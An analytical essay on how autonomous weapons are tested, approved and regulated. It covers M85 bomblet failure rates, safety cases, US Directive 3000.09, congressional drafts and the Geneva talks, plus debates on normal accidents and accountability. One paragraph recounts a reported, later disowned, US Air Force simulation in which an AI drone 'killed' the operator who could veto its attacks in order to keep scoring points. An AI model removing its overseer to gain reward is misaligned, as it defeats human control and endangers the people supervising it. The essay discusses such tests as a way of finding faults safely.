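The M85, a small Israeli-made bomblet, shows how much test results can differ from results in war. Some artillery shells scatter 49 of them at a time. Each bomblet has a fuze that should explode it on impact and a self-destruct mechanism in case it doesn't. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill civilians for years. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, recalls that failure rates as low as 1 per cent in producers' tests convinced many countries, including Norway, to buy such bomblets. When British forces fired M85s in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail.

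King and colleagues compared the failure rate of M85 bomblets in tests with the rate among those Israel used in southern Lebanon in 2006. In a large Norwegian trial that year, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11 per cent. At three sites in Lebanon where a clearance team could establish how many bomblets had landed, at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent failed. In total, about 42 of the 392 bomblets at these sites were duds, roughly ten times the rate in the trial.

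The clearance teams heard only about places where duds remained, so the sites were not a random sample, but this can't explain the difference. If the true rate had been 1 per cent, a shell would leave six or more duds, as one of these did, only about one time in 100,000. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their figures. And conditions in Lebanon were favourable, with fairly new ammunition, professional gun crews and mostly hard ground.

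The test results were good partly because the Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, on which the impact fuze works well. The self-destruct mechanism was therefore tested in only 35 of the 9,408 cases, and it failed in nine of them. The other 95 duds had never armed, a fault that disables both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism meant to back it up. The published failure rate was also an average across propellant charges. The rate was 0.92 per cent with the weaker charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one, which spins the shell faster, and some other countries' guns can fire an even stronger charge.

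The tenfold gap may not apply to other weapons. Bomblets are light and easily disturbed by mud or branches, and King and colleagues think that their reliability drops more between trials and combat than that of larger munitions. A dud is also a different kind of failure from an attack on the wrong person. But as with bomblets, trials of autonomous weapons could easily leave a safeguard almost untested. If a drone's recognition software errs once in 1,000 trials, 30,000 trials will test the independent monitor only about 30 times. To test it properly, engineers have to cause errors on purpose, for example by feeding false labels to the main computer.

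Good test results can also make people less careful with a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate led British forces in Iraq to take less care with the M85.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) accompanied a new issue of the study after Lithuania withdrew from the treaty that bans cluster munitions. The organisation rejects claims that any cluster bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The notice presents no new field measurements, so its conclusion about the latest designs rests on the judgement of an experienced organisation rather than on tests.

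### Proofs and safety cases

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, such as never closing the firing circuit after registering an empty hand. Such a proof covers cases that no tester thought of, and it would have exposed a coding mistake in ED-209's countdown. In a DARPA project that ended in 2017, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around a small operating system with a proof of correctness. Professional hackers who started with control of the camera's computer could not reach the flight controls.

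A proof depends on assumptions, for example that the processor works and that the specification describes what people want. It also needs a precise statement to prove. Formal verification therefore suits the simple checks that an independent monitor can make, such as "never fire outside this area", which is precise enough if the position reading is correct. "Never fire at a civilian" is too imprecise to prove, and more powerful methods of proof, including AI, can't make it precise.

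Engineers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University did this for small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Those networks take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could state exactly which advice would be wrong. For a network that labels camera images, engineers might prove that brightening one picture by up to 2 per cent never changes its label. That proof wouldn't cover any other picture or show that the original label was right.

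A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For ED-209, the main claim might be that it doesn't shoot people who have put down their guns in a lit room. A proof could show that the software cancels the countdown once it registers an empty hand. Unarmed trials could show how often it registers one, and bench tests could show what happens when a camera fails. The safety case lets critics see which claims lack support, though it doesn't produce new evidence. After an update, it also helps engineers work out which tests to repeat.

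The people who write safety cases usually want the system to pass, which makes the cases less reliable. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case's authors had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A safety case for an autonomous weapon would have less experience behind it, and it would have the same flaw if its authors also started by assuming the weapon was safe.

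### When a failed test is good news

In June 2023 the Guardian reported on a US Air Force simulation that never took place, in which an AI drone "killed" its operator, who could veto its attacks and so keep it from scoring points. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story, said that he had meant a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that if the simulation had been real, the test would have worked as intended, because testers run simulations to discover such behaviour while it is harmless. The developers could then have corrected it or, if they couldn't reduce the risk enough, abandoned the design.

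Wood also warns that if every failed test leads to calls to cancel a project, developers will hide failures instead of preventing them. For example, a manufacturer that knew about the F-22's date-line fault could have kept the aircraft away from the date line and told nobody. The air force would have discovered the fault only when it needed to fight there.

This is a good reply to critics who treat any failure in development as proof that a weapon can never be safe. It covers a failure that a company calls a test only if the failure hurts no one and someone corrects the fault and tests again. The failure that killed Kinney did not meet those conditions. Russia's trials over Zaporizhzhia may also teach its engineers something, but the people who live there suffer for it. Wood accepts that some failures are intolerable, especially when they persist in weapons already in use.

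A test failure is more serious when it comes late. In Butler and Finelli's example, the failure rate fell more than a thousandfold between the first correction and the sixth, so a run of early failures is normal and easy to fix. If a weapon attacks the wrong person in its final operational test, the fault has gone undetected through simulation, bench tests and unarmed trials. The testers then need to correct the fault and also find out which earlier stage should have caught it and what else that stage missed.

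## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and on what evidence

Testing keeps a faulty weapon out of service only if someone must consider the results and can reject the weapon. No international body has that power. Each state approves its own weapons, usually through officials and lawyers in its defence ministry, and few states publish the decisions.

### The weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on indiscriminate attacks, covers any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". (The British campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision.)

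The reviewers are mostly military lawyers. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether an army can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal or expected use, so they don't have to rule out every conceivable misuse. For a drone that searches for targets, they would need to know how often its software makes mistakes, in what surroundings, and what the drone does after a mistake. They can't work this out from a specification, so they depend on the testers.

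Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Lawyers who learn that a drone confuses farmers with fighters might allow its use against warships and forbid it over land. Someone then has to turn that condition into an instruction for crews or, better, a limit built into the machine.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but researchers know of only about 20 that review weapons systematically. Others may do so without announcing it, and some probably rely on the country that sold them the weapon, which may have tested it for a different climate and enemy. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a method, a standard of proof or an independent reviewer. The United States, which never joined, has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own rules.

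Lawyers developed this review procedure for weapons that stay the same for years. Suppose a review takes six weeks and the developers update a drone's software every four. If the army waits for each review, its crews go without corrections in the meantime, including fixes for dangerous faults. If it doesn't wait, they always use software that lawyers haven't finished reviewing. Reviewing only the important updates is hard because nobody can tell from the size of an update to a neural network how much it matters.

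One way to avoid reviewing every update is to approve a range of uses instead of a single version of the weapon. The lawyers would specify the kinds of target, the surroundings and the minimum test results, and an update would need a new review only if it took the weapon outside those limits. But someone would still have to repeat the tests after every update to check that the weapon was within them.

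### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public rules for approving autonomous weapons. They are set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The directive is department policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

The department's testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, no matter how it buys them. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they test again to make sure critical safety features still work. A change in how the weapon switches between operating states may require them to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

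The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't give any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, because a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use.

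| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Evidence about failures | A design that reduces them and takes account of risks to non-targets, with a plan for testing | Test results from realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
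| Stopping and correcting the weapon | A design that ends an attack or consults the operator if it can't stay within the commander's limits | Clear procedures for switching functions off, and proof of quick reprogramming |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This is close to approving a range of uses, but how wide the range is depends on who decides which differences are substantial. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

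Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to be autonomous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

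The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, since its crew may need it at once and it isn't meant to attack people. But such weapons have caused several of the known accidents, and a weapon aimed at objects can still kill people, as when a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet with two people aboard in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, so the exemption removes only the extra scrutiny by senior officials.

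In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't extend to testing or legal review, so on paper the weapon still needs both.

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), this doesn't require manual control. It may be enough for a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A drone that nobody can recall could therefore meet the requirement if somebody chose the place and time carefully enough.

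There seems to be no public list of the weapons the department has approved, refused or exempted. Congress gets more information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, recent laws require the department to report approvals and deployments to the defence committees every year through 2029, and to brief them within 30 days of any change to the directive. The defence law for 2026 also requires it to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must name the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Members of Congress can therefore find out that the department skipped a review, but perhaps only after the weapon is in use.

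### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No new version had become public by 5 December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies.

The memorandum could lead to stricter or looser rules. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without naming them. Duplicate forms would qualify, but an official in a hurry might also count a month of trials at dusk.

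Another provision requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier withdraws in the middle of a war or an enemy steals the supplier's access. However, a manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault in its weapons could not switch them off itself and would have to persuade the government to ground them.

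A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic preceded the memorandum. The Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. A supplier may know better than its customer how its model fails, but its refusal is a weak substitute for a weapon review because another supplier may agree to the same use.

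Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether adversaries might cause accidents on purpose. An enemy who tricked an American weapon into killing people in an allied country could turn that country against the American bases there. Gallego thus presents testing against deception as a military need as well as a humanitarian one, which may persuade people who see safety rules mainly as an obstacle.

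### What Congress might add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the main requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its use of force. The weapon would need fail-safes that let people take manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

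The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most useful part. A pin had already failed on another country's gun before the accident at Lohatla, but South Africa didn't know. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so recording them can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The repository would work only if units reported their own mistakes, and a unit that fears losing its weapon or its commander has a reason not to report them.

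The committee took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which shows how much qualifications can weaken such requirements. The bill calls for supervision and a means of ending an attack only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design requirements apply only as far as practicable. Under that wording, a manufacturer could build a drone without a radio receiver and argue that the design makes a stop order inappropriate. The bill also calls for fail-safes that enable manual control when an enemy jams the weapon, but nobody can manually control a distant drone that has lost its only link.

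The House committee's version, which Liang calls sparer, would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave it more discretion. If Congress enacted the Senate's requirements instead, a later defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting Pentagon policy.

Neither version has become law. The full House passed its bill in July. In the Senate, a motion to take up the committee's bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to the overall level of defence spending and to the conflict with Iran, which had little to do with autonomous weapons. Staff from both chambers have been working on a compromise since September, and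 in mid-November Legal 500 still considered a final law likely. Congress was still arguing over the bill on 5 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Negotiators could easily drop the fail-safe rules and the repository in a bargain over other issues.

Under the Senate draft, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Congress created this office in 1983 to make testing independent of the people who develop and buy weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, though Congress hasn't settled the budget.

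The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so testing can continue with a smaller office. But the office approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons and evaluates whether the tests were realistic enough. With fewer people, it can examine fewer plans, and the directive gives it extra work with each significant software change. A service that wants a weapon would then more often be the main judge of its own tests.

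### The case for speed

Reviews can also lead to deaths by delaying weapons that soldiers need. If a base has no defence against small drones, for example, its soldiers are at risk until a suitable weapon is approved. The White House memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and that America's competitors are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which is not public, says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

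Hegseth went furthest in a January memo on AI strategy. He wrote, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what its users want. This may be true of a particular weapon facing a particular threat, but it can't be true of every weapon at every error rate. Finding out where it holds requires measuring the errors, and that takes time.

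The case for speed is most convincing for counter-drone weapons. On 28 September Hegseth ordered faster approvals for them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main changes:

- One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
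- Officials will give interim or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Drones are a real problem, since unauthorised flights over American bases have surged.

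Some of these changes reduce safety only slightly. A second review that repeats the first adds months of delay and hardly any information. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. A weapon that rams drones over an empty desert base might drop burning wreckage on houses at a base beside a town, and an Anvil interceptor has started a large fire during a trial. The M85 bomblet performed well on hard, flat gravel in Norway and far worse in Lebanon, so officials who accept another service's results need to check where the weapon was tested.

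The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyers have their information, so they can still insist on proper test results first. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version of the memo, which requires officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither account mentions a similar record for someone who approves a weapon that later hits the wrong target, so an official who follows these incentives will tend to approve.

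The corrected memo also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The adviser may be independent, but the reviews still pass through the organisation that is supposed to get weapons into use quickly. Many counter-drone weapons are probably also exempt from the directive's senior review, because they defend bases against objects. For those weapons, the main checks left are the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth is accelerating.

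The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be ready for initial operations by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its organisers want the power to acquire weapons, and that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The 2023 directive already applies to every command, but it assigns the task of submitting weapons for senior review to the military departments, defence agencies and the special operations command. If the new command buys its own drones, the rewritten directive should specify who submits them for review.

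### Britain and China

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and its military lawyers review weapons at several stages of procurement. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". As with the American phrase, setting limits before launch could count as involvement. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added rules that require its organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI and to keep assessing risks throughout a system's life, which suits software that changes after approval. But Britain doesn't normally publish its weapon reviews, so outsiders can't see how strictly it applies these requirements.

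In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning only autonomous weapons with certain features: lethality, full autonomy throughout a mission, no possibility of termination, indiscriminate effects, and learning that takes the weapon beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the proposal would prohibit almost nothing, because a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding an off switch, even one that doesn't work under jamming.

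### The Geneva text

In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks endorsed non-binding guiding principles that include weapon reviews and risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. The expert group's December 2025 draft is more specific. Besides its rules on unanticipated effects and deactivation, it covers testing before use and the investigation of incidents afterwards. The experts kept revising the text until they adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, so details may have changed.

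The agreed definition determines which weapons these provisions cover, and it probably excludes a weapon that malfunctions and fires without the required approval.

Delegations disagreed about the phrase "realistic simulations" in the passage on testing. If the text required only simulations, a state could run easy ones and say it had complied. The word "realistic" would require the state to show that its simulations resembled the battlefield, which is hard to do. A reader could also take the phrase to mean that simulations are enough on their own.

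"Predictability" caused a similar dispute. Commanders need a weapon to be predictable so they can judge the expected harm to civilians, but armies want software that can handle situations its designers didn't foresee, and no weapon is fully predictable in war. A possible compromise would be to require predictable limits. A commander would have to know how far a drone can fly, for how long, and how many attacks it can make, but not which vehicle it will choose.

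The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the group works, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference's president told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

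The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the states have agreed to produce an instrument after more than ten years of discussion, but a voluntary one would still leave each state to judge its own weapons.

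In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, had supported a call for negotiations. They could write a treaty without the objectors, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons didn't need those countries' consent, they could agree on clearer rules for testing and deactivation, but the treaty would not bind some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

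### Would any of these rules have stopped ED-209?

ED-209 starts out as a police robot, so most of these rules, which cover only weapons for war, would not apply until Jones sold it to the army.

| Rule | What it would probably have done |
|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Kept the robot out of service, or away from people, if the lawyers had seen tests with suspects who give up |
| Directive 3000.09 | Required realistic tests, working controls and two senior approvals, with no exemption, because the robot attacks people |
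| Senate draft | Added a manual override, and perhaps a record of Kinney's death for later buyers |
| Geneva draft | Required a means of deactivation, if states had made the text binding |
| China's proposal | Banned the robot only if it met every condition, which is doubtful because its designers meant it to be controllable |

The directive would have been Jones's biggest obstacle. A robot that shoots a man who has obeyed it, while technicians fail to switch it off, should fail both the operational test and the requirement for clear deactivation procedures. A waiver would have let Jones skip review by the three senior officials, but the robot would still have had to pass the test.

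Still, none of these rules would have saved Kinney, who died at a company's sales demonstration before any customer had to approve the robot for use. The directive requires a second approval before operational use, and its definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments.

How well the rules worked would also have depended on who applied them. Jones says he has a guaranteed military sale, so someone on the buying side had apparently decided to take the robot before seeing whether it worked. Reviewers who answered to that buyer would have been under pressure to approve it. Testers outside the buyer's control, with enough staff to run their own trials in a crowded room, would have had the best chance of stopping the sale.

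## Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who answers for it

Independent testers might have kept ED-209 out of the army, but no testing programme finds every fault in every weapon. An army that uses autonomous weapons for long enough will kill someone it didn't mean to attack. It therefore has to decide how much of this risk it may impose on others, and the victims' families will want to know who answers for the deaths.

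### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so seemingly unconnected parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff have time to fix a timetable error before it causes other problems, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know what to watch for.

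Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre also describes. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed its position. A pressure valve then opened as it should, but it stuck open and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

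Scharre argues that modern weapons are also complex and tightly coupled. An autonomous weapon combines sensors, recognition software, navigation and a firing circuit, and a wrong reading can lead to a shot within a fraction of a second. He considers the two Patriot shootings of 2003 normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A weapon also faces an enemy trying to make it fail, which a power station normally doesn't.

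A person who can stop and think makes a system less tightly coupled. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, a consideration nobody had built into the system, so he reported a malfunction. The alarm was false because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

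Perrow's conclusion is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. Any accident with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually if a system runs for long enough. An army needs to know whether to expect one every month or every 500 years, and the theory doesn't give a rate. Some critics also doubt that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has pointed out that there were warnings. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lessons never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. South Africa similarly never heard about the broken pin on another country's gun. Perrow's theory is a good reason to expect surprises, but it can make an avoidable accident seem inevitable.

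### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. On a carrier, crews practise constantly, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can halt flying. When a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day.

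The US Navy's submarines have a similar record. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the last of these, the USS Thresher, it introduced SUBSAFE, a strict system for inspecting and certifying the parts that keep water out. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Complex and tightly coupled machines can therefore be very safe, but the organisations that achieve this have advantages that armies often lack in war.

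A carrier crew gets constant practice by doing its real job, launching and landing aircraft. The crew of an autonomous weapon can rehearse launches, but not its response to a trick that the enemy hasn't tried yet. Autonomous weapons also operate in less stable surroundings. The water pressure on a submarine at a given depth never changes, whereas an enemy may change its decoys every week, and developers then have to update the software.

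Open reporting is probably the hardest to achieve. The sailor on the Carl Vinson knew the tool was missing, and his officers rewarded him for saying so. But an army may never find out that its drone hit the wrong house, and if it does, it has reason to keep the fault secret because an enemy could exploit it.

In war, crews may also skip safety steps to save time. In July 1967, off Vietnam, an electrical surge fired a rocket from a parked aircraft on the carrier USS Forrestal, starting a fire that killed 134 people. To launch aircraft faster, the crew had been connecting the rockets' firing cables before the aircraft reached the catapults, which removed a safeguard.

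The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, but Sagan found so many near misses that he largely sided with Perrow. For autonomous weapons, the reply to Perrow works best for a ship's defensive gun, which has a permanent crew and a narrow task, and worst for cheap drones that a newly trained unit launches by the hundred and does not recover.

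### Would soldiers do worse?

Soldiers also kill the wrong people, out of fear, confusion or anger. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Even an imperfect machine would reduce civilian deaths if it did better than people. A robot can wait until it is surer of its target, it doesn't get angry, and it needn't distort information to fit expectations, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Arkin suggests in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that there may even be a moral duty to use such weapons if they can reduce casualties.

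Arkin and others often cite a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, for instance by damaging property unnecessarily. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* objects that such arguments underestimate human soldiers. The survey is the wrong evidence for comparing error rates, because reports of damaged property don't show how often soldiers shoot someone they shouldn't.

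The comparative argument has four premises:

1. The machine makes fewer wrong attacks than soldiers would in the same situations.
2. Someone can measure this well enough to know it.
3. The army uses the machine in place of soldiers, and doesn't attack more often as a result.
4. The total number of wrong attacks is what matters.

The first premise is plausible for some tasks. A robot that enters a room ahead of soldiers can wait to see whether the person inside is armed. But a gun that protects a crowded base can't wait, because other people's lives depend on it. Staying calm also doesn't prevent a machine from mistaking a mop for a rifle.

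The second premise is harder to defend. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) points out that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the weapon's. An army could partly fix this by putting soldiers and the weapon through the same staged encounters and counting the mistakes. But the results might not hold in combat, where fear leads soldiers to make more mistakes and dust interferes with detectors.

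Bo also argues that people and machines cause errors together. People choose the training pictures and the target profile, and software influences what people decide. Bo cites a report on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark suspected fighters in Gaza. One source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. If such a strike kills the wrong man, it is hard to say whether the error was human or mechanical. An army can avoid this problem by comparing how many wrong attacks whole units make with and without the weapon.

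The third premise may fail because autonomous weapons are convenient. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and get one in 100 wrong, for a total of ten wrong attacks. Autonomous drones get only one in 200 wrong, but they are cheap and put no pilot at risk, so the army carries out 5,000 attacks with them and gets 25 wrong. Each attack is less likely to go wrong, but civilians are worse off unless the extra attacks prevent other deaths.

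In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) cast doubt on the fourth premise with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, which shows that fewer deaths overall don't always make a policy fair. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Under this policy 11 people die, but the million whose risk has risen fivefold have good reason to complain. An autonomous weapon could be unfair in the same way if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but more mistakes about farmers carrying long tools.

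Simpson and Müller still think some autonomous weapons could be acceptable. A dam might collapse and drown the villagers below it, but it is worth building if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. Similarly, Simpson and Müller would allow an autonomous weapon if enemy civilians face less risk from an army that uses it than from an all-human army, and if the risk is as low as technology can make it.

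This is a better test than Arkin's because it accounts for the risk to the people who have to bear it. Simpson and Müller admit that it is hard to predict whether real weapons will pass. The test also assumes that the war would happen anyway. If a government goes to war only because robots will do the fighting, the fair comparison is between the risk to civilians in that war and their risk in peacetime.

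### Scattered errors or a massacre

Two fleets with the same average error rate can have very different chances of a massacre. Suppose each fleet carries out 1,000 attacks. In the first, each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared fault makes every attack go wrong, and otherwise none do. The expected number of wrong attacks is one in both cases.

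| Wrong attacks out of 1,000 | Chance with independent errors | Chance with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| One | 37% | 0 |
| Two to nine | 26% | 0 |
| Ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 (all 1,000 attacks) |

The fleet with the shared fault is about 9,000 times as likely as the other fleet to make ten or more wrong attacks, yet it will almost always look safer. An army could fight several wars with it, see no wrong attacks, and conclude that it was far better than soldiers, who often make scattered mistakes.

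A shared fault could be worse on average than separate faults, even if the expected number of direct victims is the same, because it could cause more indirect deaths. A thousand wrong attacks at once could destroy a town and overwhelm every hospital nearby. Scharre also warns that mass failures could escalate a crisis. A government that has just lost a town may retaliate before anyone can persuade it that the cause was a software fault.

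Human errors aren't fully independent either. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. But some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. A fault shared by 1,000 drones would affect all of them, without the exceptions seen among the soldiers.

Commanders can reduce the danger of a shared fault by launching the drones in batches. If they send 50 at a time and check the results before sending more, the fault can spoil at most 50 attacks, and the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 1 to 0.05. Batching does little about independent errors. It also works only if someone can see what the first batch hit, which may be impossible when an enemy jams the radio links. A limit on acceptable risk should therefore cover the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

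### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that using truly autonomous weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly take the blame for what they do. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin".
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for a wrongful killing if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned to make choices they couldn't predict.
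3. The commander can't fairly answer for it either, because an order doesn't determine what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
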